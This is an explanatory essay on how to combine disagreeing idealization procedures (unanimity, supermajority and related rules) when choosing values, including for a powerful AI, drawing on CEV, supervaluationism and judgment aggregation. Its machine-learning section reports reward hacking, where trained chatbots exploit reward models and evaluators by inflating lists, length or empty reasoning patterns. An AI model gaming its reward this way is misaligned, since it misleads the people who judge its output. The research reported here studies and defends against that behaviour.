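# Supermajority, trimmed and weighted agreement among idealization procedures

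## Why idealization procedures disagree, and how one of them can block the rest

An idealization procedure is a specified way of improving a person's or group's reflection so that the result can guide what they value. For example, it might give them more information, more time, or a debate among copies of themselves. Philosophers use such procedures to explain what is good for a person or what she has reason to do. Some AI researchers have taken up the idea as a way to choose a goal for a very powerful AI system, since its designers may not trust their own present opinions to supply one.

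Both groups face the difficulty that there are many ways to improve reflection, and these need not lead to the same values. One response is to act only on what every procedure endorses. This avoids picking a favourite, but it lets a single odd procedure block all the others, which raises the question of whether a weaker kind of agreement would do better. Very little has been published on that question directly. Most of the relevant arguments come from neighbouring problems: vague words, voting on judgments, robust statistics, and decisions under moral uncertainty.

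### Values as the outcome of reflection

Idealizing subjectivism is the view that a thing has intrinsic value, relative to some person, exactly when and because she would favour it after going through an idealization procedure. "Favour" covers wanting, approving, intending and similar attitudes. Someone who thinks reflection merely helps people notice values that exist anyway can accept the "exactly when" but reject the "because", and so reject the view.

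Idealization is most clearly appealing when a present desire rests on a mistake. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the case of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. The usual fix is to ask what she would want if she had full information about her options. But most versions of idealization are meant to do more than correct factual errors. They are also meant to turn a person's conflicting and changing wishes into something orderly enough to act on.

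In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wanted to be, and had grown up farther together. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI acts on these extrapolated wishes only to the extent that they agree.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later, plainer restatement, suggests how far such agreement among people might reach. Nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to become paperclips but still differ over the best pizza toppings. Whether procedures agree is a separate question, which arises even for one person, because a designer can spell out "knew more" and "thought faster" in several ways.

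### Why procedures end in different places

Suppose two procedures give a woman the same library and the same thousand years to read it, but start her on different shelves. If she spends her first decades on the writings of monks, they will influence how she later reads the economists, and the reverse is true if she starts with the economists. Because each thing she learns changes how she is inclined to interpret the next, her final values may be path dependent, differing between the two procedures even though she eventually reads everything in both.

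Large life choices have the same structure. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) contrasts a secular life with a religious one, and a life in the arts with a life in business. She asks how we are to compare what we would love and hate as the different people we would become.

Sobel had argued, in an earlier paper of 1994, against trying to remove the effect with an adviser who samples every candidate life before judging. According to the reconstruction in *Against utilitarianism*, a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, an adviser who lives the lives one after another comes to the later ones knowing too much to respond as their real owner would. An adviser who forgets each life before starting the next avoids that problem but may give contradictory judgments at different times, and some further rule then has to weigh them. *Against utilitarianism*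 replies that the argument demands an adviser who never errs, and that no moral system could meet that demand. This seems right as a defence of imperfect advisers, but it does not remove the dependence on order.

Yudkowsky expected something similar. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer, being educated for years until he could write the code of a friendly AI, and says that versions of Fred whose histories diverged through quantum chance "would probably write different AIs". He calls it "spread" when a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable or random. Convergence is also possible, since long enough reflection might remove the effect of the order of the early lessons. Nobody has run anything close to such a procedure, so we don't know how much that order would affect the final result.

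Other disagreements would remain even if order made no difference, because some inner conflicts are not about facts. In another of Yudkowsky's stories, Fred wants to kill Steve. His real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. No fact about Steve decides which of these attitudes idealization should strengthen. Yudkowsky would strengthen the hope, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self. Nearly everyone will agree, but this is still a choice about how to build the procedure, and people choose differently in less extreme cases, such as how far loyalty to one's family should yield to concern for strangers. Many philosophers work by reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgments about cases to each other until they fit. Two people who give different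 weight to the simplicity of a principle can do this with all the same facts and reach different conclusions.

Procedures also differ in details that look like engineering. If the procedure is a debate among copies, someone has to decide who speaks first, whether the copies see each other's answers before giving their own, and what happens if they never agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiment on language models in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gives some idea of how much these choices can matter. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. Three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated who was to blame. In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's answers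 and tried again, for at most four rounds. In the other, the models spoke in turn, so later speakers knew the earlier verdicts before giving their own.

When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28.2% and 41.2% of the same debates. For both formats, the researchers fitted a statistical model that separates inertia (how much more likely a speaker is to give a verdict if it gave the same one in the previous round) from conformity (how much more likely a speaker is to give a verdict with each time another participant has already voiced it). When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 and Gemini were both highly conforming relative to Claude. GPT-4.1 therefore seemed more willing to yield when the models took turns than when they answered simultaneously,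 even though the dilemmas were the same. Between 9.4% and 17.4% of the simultaneous debates, depending on the pair, ended without agreement, so a procedure built on debate also needs a rule for deadlock.

These were chatbots, since superseded, judging strangers, and four short rounds are far from idealized reflection. Copies of a single person might also differ less from one another than three companies' products do. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a debate's format as neutral. Some experimenters already take precautions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a deliberation in which judges read the first round of arguments in one order and the second in reverse, because readers may give undue weight to whatever comes first or last. Reversal balances the order but doesn't eliminate it, and choosing to reverse is another design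 decision. Using a further procedure to choose among the designs raises the same question about that procedure.

### Two readings of what a procedure does

The significance of disagreement between idealization procedures depends on what one thinks a procedure does. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted by Sobel, illustrates this with a watch. Replacing the battery and cleaning the mechanism make sense because the time of day is independent of the watch, so the watch can get it right or wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and there would be no such reason to maintain the watch.

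On the *instrument reading*, there is a truth about value, and a good idealization procedure tends to find it, as a good watch tends to show the right time. On the *constitutive reading*, which idealizing subjectivists accept, the procedure's output makes something valuable.

Enoch thinks this is a problem for subjectivists, because the natural reason to improve a procedure is that it will then track the truth better, and they deny that there is an independent truth to track. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his later answer to Sobel, describes the position he is attacking. Its defenders say that our responses constitute the facts about value, but they rarely let all of our actual responses count, and privilege some. Enoch concedes that the problem is less serious for a theorist who openly sets out to revise the ordinary concept of value.

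Sobel replies that there is a good reason to idealize that needs no independent truth. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is about equally hungry each time, and vary the order of the flavours in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. These steps give her a more accurate idea of what each flavour is like, and her preference then determines which is best. They don't assume that any flavour is best independently of her liking it.

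This seems a good answer for procedures that acquaint a person with her options. It helps less with procedures that make her more empathetic, or that reconcile her loyalties with her principles, because the problem there isn't that she misjudges what an option would be like. A subjectivist can therefore have good reasons to exclude some procedures and still have several left that those reasons give no basis for choosing between.

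On the instrument reading, procedures that disagree are like watches that show different times. If nine watches show noon and a tenth shows four o'clock, at least one is wrong. The nine are evidence for noon, although weaker evidence than they seem if their owners all set them by the same church clock, and the tenth may be the only one that works. On the constitutive reading, there is no independent answer for the procedures to get wrong. If several procedures have equal standing and their outputs conflict, the obvious conclusion is that the question has no determinate answer. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* proposed that if some well-informed versions of himself recommended life A and others life B, it would be reasonable to call the two lives incomparable. He likened the case to the word "bald", which ought to have borderline cases. The constitutive reading leaves less room for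 mistakes, but a simulation may still fail to carry out the procedure it was supposed to run, or a procedure may never have deserved to count.

The two readings can also combine. A woman who believes that a thousand years of reflection would constitute her values might run a one-week simulation to predict the result. The simulation would then be an instrument in Enoch's sense, used to predict the outcome of the longer reflection rather than to tell the time of day. CEV is somewhat like this. In the discussion under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, one commenter says that ideal adviser theories are "metaphysical" accounts of what is good, whereas CEV is epistemic. An AI following CEV would be estimating what people would want, and an engineer could leave open whether their wanting it makes it good.

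### The outlier veto

Some procedures nobody wants to count, such as a blow to the head or a course of brainwashing. Call the procedures that may count the *admissible set*. Each of them returns a *verdict* on a proposal or a value claim, either approval or rejection, or else a score. A procedure "endorses" a claim, in the usual shorthand, when the reflection it specifies ends in approval of it. The *unanimity rule* accepts a claim only if every procedure in the admissible set endorses it. (CEV itself asks for strong agreement among people, not total agreement, and for more of it before some actions than before others.)

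The rule accepts only claims that every procedure endorses, so adding a procedure to the admissible set can remove accepted claims but never add any. Failing to accept a claim is also different from accepting its opposite. If nine procedures approve a proposal and one rejects it, the rule endorses neither the proposal nor its rejection, and the default stays in place.

An *outlier procedure* is one whose verdict lies far from those of nearly all the others. The term does not imply that the procedure is wrong. Under the unanimity rule, an outlier procedure can block a claim alone, however many others endorse it. This power is called the *outlier veto*.

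The veto is a problem even if no procedure is especially eccentric. If each procedure endorses a good claim with probability *p*, independently of the rest, all *n* procedures endorse it with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.95, this is about 36% with 20 procedures and about 8% with 50. With 14 or more procedures, the rule rejects most good claims even though each procedure endorses 95% of them. For a good claim to have a 90% chance of getting past 20 procedures, each would have to endorse it with a probability of about 99.5%.

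The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the procedures fail independently. They start from the same person and probably share much of their design, so they will tend to fail together. Suppose that half of each procedure's 5% chance of rejecting a good claim comes from a shared flaw that makes all of them reject it at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. Each procedure still endorses a good claim 95% of the time.

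| Procedures | All endorse, if failures are independent | All endorse, if half of each one's failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 75% |
| 20 | 36% | 58% |
| 50 | 8% | 27% |

Shared flaws weaken the effect. If the procedures share all their failures, the figure stays at 95% however many procedures there are. Otherwise, it keeps falling as the set grows. This is awkward, because the reason for having many procedures was to avoid relying on an arbitrary few.

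The calculation also assumes the instrument reading, on which a claim can be good independently of what the procedures return. On the constitutive reading, one can still do the calculation for claims that a typical procedure endorses 95% of the time. The result then measures how often idealization gives no answer, and it is debatable whether that is a failure.

### Ten procedures and one proposal

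Suppose that ten procedures score a proposal, with a positive score counting as approval, and return

6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and −10.

Nine procedures approve the proposal. The tenth objects more strongly than any of the nine approves, but the average score is still positive, at 3. In a severe variant, the tenth score is −100 and the others are unchanged, so the average falls to −6. The unanimity rule blocks the proposal in both versions, and would also block it if the tenth score were −1.

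The unanimity rule uses only the sign of each score, so it has the advantage of needing no common scale. Averaging assumes that a 5 from one procedure means as much as a 5 from another, and nothing in the procedures guarantees this. The drawback of ignoring magnitude is that a faint reservation has the same blocking effect as a forecast of catastrophe.

The scores also don't show why the tenth procedure dissents. Perhaps it was a debate in which a fanatic spoke first and the other copies conformed. If the proposal is good, the veto has then produced a *wrongful block*, in which a mistaken dissenting procedure stops a good proposal. Or perhaps the tenth procedure ran for longer than the rest and found a harm to beings that the others had overlooked. A rule that let the nine prevail would then produce a *wrongful override*, accepting a bad proposal that a dissenting procedure had rightly rejected.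 The strangeness of the tenth verdict doesn't help much in telling these cases apart. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and at long distance she finds it "blankly incomprehensible". A verdict could look like that to her whether the procedure was broken or had simply gone further than the others.

There are four main ways to relax the unanimity rule. A *supermajority bar* accepts a claim if a set share of the procedures, more than half but not all, endorses it. *Trimming* discards a fixed share of the verdicts, starting with the most extreme, and combines the rest. *Credence weights* give more influence to the procedures one trusts more. A *conditional veto* lets a dissenting procedure block a claim only if the strength of its objection, or its credence weight, passes a set level.

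## The case for keeping strict unanimity

Each of the four relaxations requires the designer to choose at least one number. A supermajority rule needs a threshold, and nothing in the idea of idealization makes 80% better than 85%. Trimming needs a fraction to discard, credence weighting needs a weight for each procedure, and a conditional veto needs a level at which objections begin to count. The unanimity rule needs only a list of admissible procedures, and listing the same procedure twice doesn't change the result. Although this rule amounts to a 100% threshold, the designer doesn't have to pick a point on a scale, because no procedure is left out. Drawing up the list takes judgment, but the other rules require the same list as well as the numbers.

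### Agreement without contradiction

Suppose each procedure returns a set of value claims that it endorses, and each set is consistent and *closed under logical consequence*, meaning that it contains every claim its members jointly imply. Let *A* be the set of claims that every procedure endorses.

1. If claims in *A* imply a further claim *c*, then every procedure's set contains those claims and, being closed, contains *c*.
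2. So every procedure endorses *c*, and *c* belongs to *A*. This makes *A* closed.
3. *A* is part of each procedure's set, and no part of a consistent set is inconsistent, so *A* is consistent.

Strict unanimity helps anyone who has to reason from the results. Suppose every procedure endorses the claims that fish can suffer and that it is wrong to hurt a creature for fun if it can suffer. Someone who concludes that it is wrong to hurt fish for fun knows without checking that every procedure endorses this too. Under a supermajority rule, the conclusion may lack a supermajority even if both premises have one, because different procedures may endorse each premise.

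Unanimity is also the only rule with a certain combination of attractive features. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, prove this for "perspectives" that assign truth or falsity to a stock of logically connected sentences. Carried over to idealization procedures, their five conditions are:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of verdicts.
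- The claims it accepts are closed under logical consequence.
- If the procedures agree about everything, the rule adopts what they agree on.
- Whether the rule accepts a claim depends only on the verdicts on that claim.
- Every procedure can make a difference to the result in at least one case.

The fourth condition is the easiest to doubt. A designer who drops it could, for example, take a majority vote on a few basic claims and deduce the rest from them.

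List and colleagues assume that every perspective settles every sentence, but an idealization procedure may end without a verdict, as some of the chatbot debates did. Under the unanimity rule, a missing verdict blocks the claim, because every procedure must endorse it. Treating missing verdicts as abstentions can let in contradictions. The amended rule would accept any claim that at least one procedure endorses and none rejects. Suppose that one procedure endorses only "fund the school", another only "fund the clinic", and another only "do not fund both". None of them rejects what the others endorse, so the rule accepts all three claims, which cannot all be satisfied. A defender of unanimity therefore has to let missing verdicts block claims, or exclude procedures that often deadlock.

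### Silence as a correct report

The unanimity rule often returns nothing, and its defenders can argue that this is sometimes the accurate result. The standard model for this argument is *supervaluationism*, a theory of vagueness that Kit Fine developed in a 1975 paper. On this theory, a statement containing a vague word is true only if it is true on every admissible way of making the word precise. For example, one way of making "bald" precise might draw the line at 1,000 hairs and another at 5,000. A man with no hair is bald on both, but a man with 3,000 hairs is bald only on the second, so "he is bald" is neither true nor false.

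List and colleagues apply the same treatment to morality. If no admissible moral theory permits torturing babies, it is simply true that we must not do it. Moral theories disagree about trolley problems, where a person can save several people by letting or making another die, so there may be no overall truth about what that person should do.

Strict unanimity gives no verdict when procedures disagree. This fits the constitutive reading of idealization well, since on that reading there is no fact of the matter when equally good procedures conflict. On the instrument reading, the lack of a verdict means only that the answer is unknown, so unanimity needs a different defence. If at least one procedure in the set is right about a claim, the rule cannot accept that claim when it is false, even if nobody knows which procedure is right.

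Strict unanimity can still settle some questions when the procedures disagree about others. Economists face a similar problem with inequality, because different statistical measures can rank the same two income distributions in opposite ways. In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen proposed counting one distribution as more unequal than another only if every measure in a chosen set ranks it so. The result is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs uncompared.

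To see how this would work for idealization, imagine a philanthropist who can pay for a hospital, a library or a statue of herself. Three procedures rank the options from best to worst:

| Procedure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | Library | Statue |
| 2 | Hospital | Statue | Library |
| 3 | Library | Hospital | Statue |

All three procedures rank the hospital above the statue, but they agree on no other comparison. That is enough to rule out the statue, but it gives her no agreed reason to choose between the hospital and the library.

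The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar rule in the 1980s for people who cannot settle on a single probability for an event. Such a person has a set of probability functions and leaves the status quo only if the change has a higher expected value on every one. For example, a farmer might put the chance of a wet summer anywhere between 30% and 70%. Someone offers her a bet that pays 100 if the summer is wet and costs her 60 if it is dry. At 70% the bet is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60 = 52, but at 30% it is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, so she declines. She also declines the opposite bet, which pays 100 if the summer is dry and costs 60 if it is wet, so refusing one side of a question doesn't commit her to the other.

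Bewley's farmer wants money whichever probability she uses, but idealization procedures can differ over what is worth wanting. Bewley's unanimity rule still applies to them because it depends only on which option each procedure ranks higher and never adds one procedure's score to another's.

Yudkowsky has described coherent extrapolated volition in similar terms. He later explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of extrapolated wishes, and that he was not predicting the wishes would turn out to be coherent. Where reflection could settle in several different places, he wanted the AI to "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". To satisfice is to settle for something good enough, so presumably the AI would preserve options that are good enough for each likely endpoint. The philanthropist, for example, might buy a plot of land that could take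 either building.

The remark supports acting on agreement and leaving the rest open. It gives weaker support to requiring 100% agreement, because CEV calls for strong agreement among people, not unanimity. It is also hard to combine with a strict rule, because keeping options open is itself a policy that a procedure can reject. If one procedure rejects leaving room for a future that includes meat farming, there is no unanimous support for leaving that room, and the designer would have to build the policy in as the default.

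### What inaction costs

Some questions need an answer, and declining to give one favours one side. List and colleagues recount a nineteenth-century case in New York City in which an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The fisherman who owned them replied that whales are not fish. If both the everyday and the scientific sense of "fish" are admissible, the claim that whale oil is fish oil is neither true nor false. The court still had to decide who kept the $75. It found for the inspector, but the fisherman would have won if it had declined to rule.

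Under a unanimity rule, the choice of default can matter more than the verdicts. Suppose nine procedures produce the verdict that a mine should be closed and one produces the verdict that it should be open. If the mine is already operating, the proposal to close it fails and the mine stays open, in line with the single verdict. If the company is still asking for permission to dig, the same ten verdicts defeat the proposal to open the mine, and it stays closed, in line with the other nine.

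Defenders of strict unanimity can answer that the designer should choose the default separately, and choose one that lets people change their minds later. If an AI leaves a disputed question to people, they can reconsider it in ten years, whereas a mistaken transformation of society may be impossible to undo. This is a good reason for caution about drastic proposals, but a weaker one when waiting also does permanent harm, such as deaths from a disease the AI could have cured. Unanimity therefore looks most attractive when the default is tolerable, but the rule provides no way to judge whether it is.

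Caution can also be wasteful when proposals come one at a time. Bewley's farmer declined each of two bets that together would have earned her 40 whatever the weather. She could avoid this by applying the rule to whole plans instead of single steps, since the combined bet has a positive expected value under every probability function in her set and so passes under unanimity. But someone has to notice that two blocked proposals would make an acceptable package. This is simple with two bets, but with the thousands of proposals that might come before an AI, finding such packages could be a large part of the work.

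### Removing a procedure instead of outvoting it

Under unanimity, each added procedure can only remove conclusions, so a long list may leave almost none. A defender of unanimity can accept this without relaxing the rule. She will argue that a procedure whose veto is plainly absurd should never have been on the list. On her view, the designer should remove that procedure, for a reason the designer can state, and keep requiring unanimity among the rest.

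A result from List and colleagues gives some formal support for treating removal and outvoting differently. When they drop the condition that every perspective can make a difference but keep the other four, the only rules left require unanimity within some fixed group of perspectives. Removing a procedure altogether therefore preserves consistency and closure, but overriding it only on the claims where it dissents may not.

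Removing procedures would be easy to abuse. A designer who removes a procedure because it disagrees with her has in effect outvoted it. One safeguard is to ask whether the reason for removal would have applied if the procedure had agreed with the others. If the tenth procedure is removed because it was a debate in which a fanatic spoke first, every other debate that opened that way must be removed too, even if it ended in approval. Removing a procedure must also discard all its verdicts, including vetoes the designer welcomed. It would be safer still to write down the grounds for exclusion before anyone sees a verdict.

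Even an honest designer may find no grounds for excluding a dissenting procedure, particularly on the constitutive reading, where she cannot object that it missed the truth. If no one can identify a fault in the procedure, defenders of unanimity have to let its veto stand and conclude that the question is unsettled. That is hard to accept when nine out of ten procedures agree, and it is probably the main disagreement between supporters of unanimity and supporters of weaker rules.

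### A lowest-score rule in machine learning

There seem to be no experiments that apply the unanimity rule to idealization procedures, but machine-learning researchers have tested a similar rule. To train a chatbot, developers often build a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then adjust the chatbot to raise the predicted rating. If they adjust it too much, the chatbot starts producing answers that the reward model overrates, so predicted ratings keep rising while real quality falls. This is called *overoptimization*. One defence is to train an ensemble of reward models and use only the lowest of their scores, so that an answer gets a positive score only if every model scores it positively.

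*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment by labelling the training data and grading the final answers. In one version, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the system picked the answer with the best score.

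The lowest-score rule showed no overoptimization in this test. It improved final quality over a typical single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the five scores produced roughly similar gains but led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. When the researchers used the scores to train the language model instead of to choose among its answers, the lowest-score rule reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Coste and colleagues consider the rule's lack of settings to tune a major advantage, which is also part of the case for unanimity. They warn that its caution can reduce performance, the usual complaint against unanimity.

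The resemblance is imperfect because the system always returned some answer, so the experiment didn't test the value of giving none. The lowest-score rule also compares magnitudes across models, which the unanimity rule does not. Even a positive sign means little, though, unless every model puts zero in a comparable place. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. They had to adjust the training before the lowest score across models was meaningful. Similarly, an idealization procedure's approval is only useful to the unanimity rule if the procedure's zero marks the default.

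Using human-labelled data, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked worse overall than averaging and other alternatives, although cautious rules did slightly better on one summarization task with smaller reward models. They also found faults shared by all the models in the ensemble. About 8% of the answers in one training set were in list format, but after training against the ensemble's average score, the share rose to roughly 50%. On another task, summaries doubled in length. Taking the lowest score would probably not have helped, because when all five models overrate lists, even the lowest score is too high.

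Later experiments have not shown a clear advantage for the lowest-score rule. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained their reward models over four rounds and compared several designs, including one that used the lowest score from all rounds so far. A small amount of overoptimization remained with every design. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The lowest-score rule selected a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems and averaging for 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The small model that generated the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so a test with a more accurate model might show a larger difference between the rules.

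Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Judge *j*'s score for an answer is *q* + *eⱼ*, where *q* is the answer's true quality and *eⱼ* is the judge's error. If the true quality were instead *q* + *h* and each judge's error were *eⱼ* − *h*, every score, and so every disagreement between judges, would be the same, and no one could tell the two cases apart from the scores. The same holds for idealization procedures on the instrument reading. If all ten give too much weight to the interests of the person who runs them, their verdicts won't reveal it, and the unanimity rule will accept the mistake.

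Such shared errors seem to be common among AI judges. *OSReward* (2026) compares models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard cases, and a majority vote among the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on mathematics problems using the average verdict of four evaluators. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Letting any one evaluator veto an answer might have stopped some of these, but they did not test this. In a version with a single evaluator, showing it the correct answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. Idealization has no comparable set of verified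 answers. Firm convictions, such as the wrongness of torturing babies, are probably the nearest thing, but idealized reflection is supposed to be able to correct convictions too.

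## Requiring a supermajority of procedures

A supermajority rule accepts a claim if at least a share *q* of the admissible procedures endorse it. Otherwise the default stays in place, as it does under unanimity. In the ten-procedure example, nine procedures approve the proposal, so it passes for any *q* up to 90%. It also passes in the severe variant, because only the number of approvals matters.

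When there are few procedures, the exact bar makes little difference. With ten procedures, bars of 81% and 90% both require nine approvals. With nine procedures, a 90% bar is the same as the unanimity rule, since eight out of nine is 89%.

A supermajority bar prevents many of the wrongful blocks that a unanimity rule would cause. If procedures that each endorse a good claim 95% of the time fail independently, lowering the bar from unanimity to 90% raises the claim's chance of passing 20 of them from 36% to about 92%, and of passing 50 from 8% to about 96%. If half of each procedure's failures come from a shared flaw, the chances under the 90% bar are about 96% and 97%. The bar must be below 95%, because a higher one would block nearly all good claims once the set of procedures was large enough. A lower bar also lets more bad claims through, so the best bar depends on how bad wrongful blocks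 are compared with wrongful overrides.

### Limited consensus

Idealized versions of a person could agree on a good deal without converging on one set of values. Suppose a woman runs fifty idealization procedures on herself. The resulting idealized selves disagree widely about religion, art and how much she owes her relatives. Two of them would have her spend her fortune on the world's largest collection of doorknobs, and the other forty-eight would not. Even if none of them is her one true idealized self, buying the doorknobs looks like a mistake by her own standards, because so few of the people she might become would want it. The unanimity rule doesn't support even this modest conclusion, because two dissenters are enough to block the claim that she should spend the money on something else.

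She might also expect almost any of the fifty to make better choices than she would without further reflection. If so, it would be odd for her to ignore what forty-eight of them agree on just because two disagree.

On the instrument reading, the forty-eight procedures that agree are evidence, like the nine watches that agree. The argument is harder to state on the constitutive reading. If all fifty procedures have equal standing and their joint endorsement is what makes something valuable, it isn't clear why endorsement by forty-eight should be enough, and a supervaluationist would say it isn't. Someone who holds the constitutive reading could still treat near-consensus as a reasonable basis for action, but she would have to give up the idea that every claim the rule accepts is a truth about her values.

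Both versions of the argument are about a single question, but a usable rule has to handle thousands. The forty-eight procedures that agree about doorknobs may not be the same forty-eight that agree about another question.

### Contradictions among accepted claims

Suppose a philanthropist is considering four projects. Claim A is that she should fund a hospital, B that she should fund a library, C a school and D a park. A fifth claim, "not all of A to D", is that at least one of those four is wrong, perhaps because funding everything would leave her with no reserve. Each of five procedures rejects a different claim:

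| Procedure | A | B | C | D | Not all of A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Every procedure is consistent, but with an 80% threshold the rule accepts all five claims, which cannot all be true. The philanthropist can't act on them, because funding all four projects violates the fifth claim and leaving one out violates one of the others. She can't usefully reason from them either, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

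Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, find the threshold needed to rule this out. They call a set of claims *minimal inconsistent* if the claims are inconsistent together but removing any one leaves the rest consistent. The five claims in the table are such a set. Let *k* be the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set among the claims under consideration. If the same threshold applies to every claim and there are *n* procedures, the accepted claims are guaranteed to be consistent only if the rule requires more than *n* − *n*/*k* endorsements, which is a share greater than 1 − 1/*k*.

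In their work on vagueness, List and colleagues prove that *k* claims are jointly consistent if more than 1 − 1/*k* of the procedures endorse each one, assuming that every procedure is itself consistent. For each claim, fewer than 1/*k* of the procedures fail to endorse it. Even if these are different procedures for each claim, together they make up less than the whole set. At least one procedure therefore endorses all *k* claims, and since that procedure is consistent, the claims must be too.

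The proof carries over well to idealization procedures. A procedure can lack a verdict on some claims, because a missing verdict counts as a failure to endorse. But each procedure's own output must be consistent, and that isn't guaranteed when a procedure leaves a person's conflicting wishes in place.

The safe bar rises quickly with *k*, from more than two thirds when *k* is 3 to more than 80% when *k* is 5 and more than 99% when *k* is 100. A safe bar can override a lone dissenter only if there are more than *k* procedures. In the table, *k* and the number of procedures are both five, so the only safe rule is unanimity. In the ten-procedure example, a bar of nine endorsements is safe as long as no minimal inconsistent set has ten or more claims.

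That condition is easy to break. List and colleagues assume that if the rule considers some claims, it must also consider their negations and the result of joining any two with "and". Ten logically independent claims can be true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and for each combination one can form the claim that it is not the actual one. These 1,024 claims are jointly inconsistent, since one of the combinations must be actual, but any 1,023 of them are consistent. So *k* is at least 1,024, and the safe threshold is above 99.9%.

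Nobody would put most of those claims to a vote, but ordinary budgets produce large sets too. Suppose there are a hundred worthy projects and money for ninety-two. If each procedure leaves out a different eight, each project may have about 92% support. A 90% rule would then accept all hundred projects and also the claim that she can't afford them all.

Falling below the safe bar makes a contradiction possible but doesn't guarantee one. If the same procedure dissents every time, the other nine endorse everything the rule accepts, so the result is as consistent as they are. Contradictions arise when different procedures dissent on different claims. The argument from limited consensus is most persuasive when one procedure is an outlier on nearly everything, but then a designer could probably find a reason to remove it. If each procedure is an outlier on something different, removing procedures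 doesn't help, and the supermajority rule is both most useful and most likely to produce a contradiction.

### Premises that pass and conclusions that fail

Even when the threshold is high enough to prevent contradictions, a conclusion that follows from accepted claims may not itself be accepted. Suppose there are ten procedures and a threshold of 80%. Procedures 1 and 2 reject only A, procedures 3 and 4 reject only B, and the other six endorse both. A and B each pass with 80% support, but the conjunction "A and B" has only 60% support and fails. Its negation has 40% support and also fails, so the rule doesn't contradict itself.

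Dietrich and List show that raising the threshold does not solve this problem. If *k* is 3 or more, a uniform rule is closed under logical consequence only if it requires unanimity. If *k* is 2, contradictions can arise only between pairs of claims, and any threshold above one half is enough.

The more premises an argument uses, the less support its conclusion is guaranteed. If each of *r* premises has support from at least a fraction *q* of the procedures, the conclusion is guaranteed support from only 1 − *r*(1 − *q*) of them. With a 95% bar, a conclusion that needs four premises may have as little as 80% support, and one that needs ten may have as little as 50%. Anyone reasoning from accepted claims therefore has to check each conclusion against the procedures. This could be a serious burden for an AI whose plans rest on long chains of reasoning.

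How serious this problem is depends on what procedures do. If they are instruments, a supermajority is evidence, and two claims can each be well supported but less well supported together. A weather forecaster can be 80% confident that Monday will be dry and 80% confident that Tuesday will be dry, but much less confident that both will be. On the constitutive reading, the supermajority makes a claim true, so it would have to be true that the philanthropist should fund the library and true that she should fund the park, but not true that she should fund both. This is hard to make sense of, so constitutive theorists have a stronger reason than anyone else to keep requiring unanimity.

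List and colleagues discuss supermajority rules as an option for someone who finds supervaluationism too strict. Simple majority voting can produce contradictions with as few as three perspectives. If one perspective accepts both A and B, another accepts only A, and another only B, majorities accept A and B separately but reject "A and B". Raising the threshold above 1 − 1/*k* restores consistency but not closure. List and colleagues don't argue that any of these rules is the right theory of vagueness.

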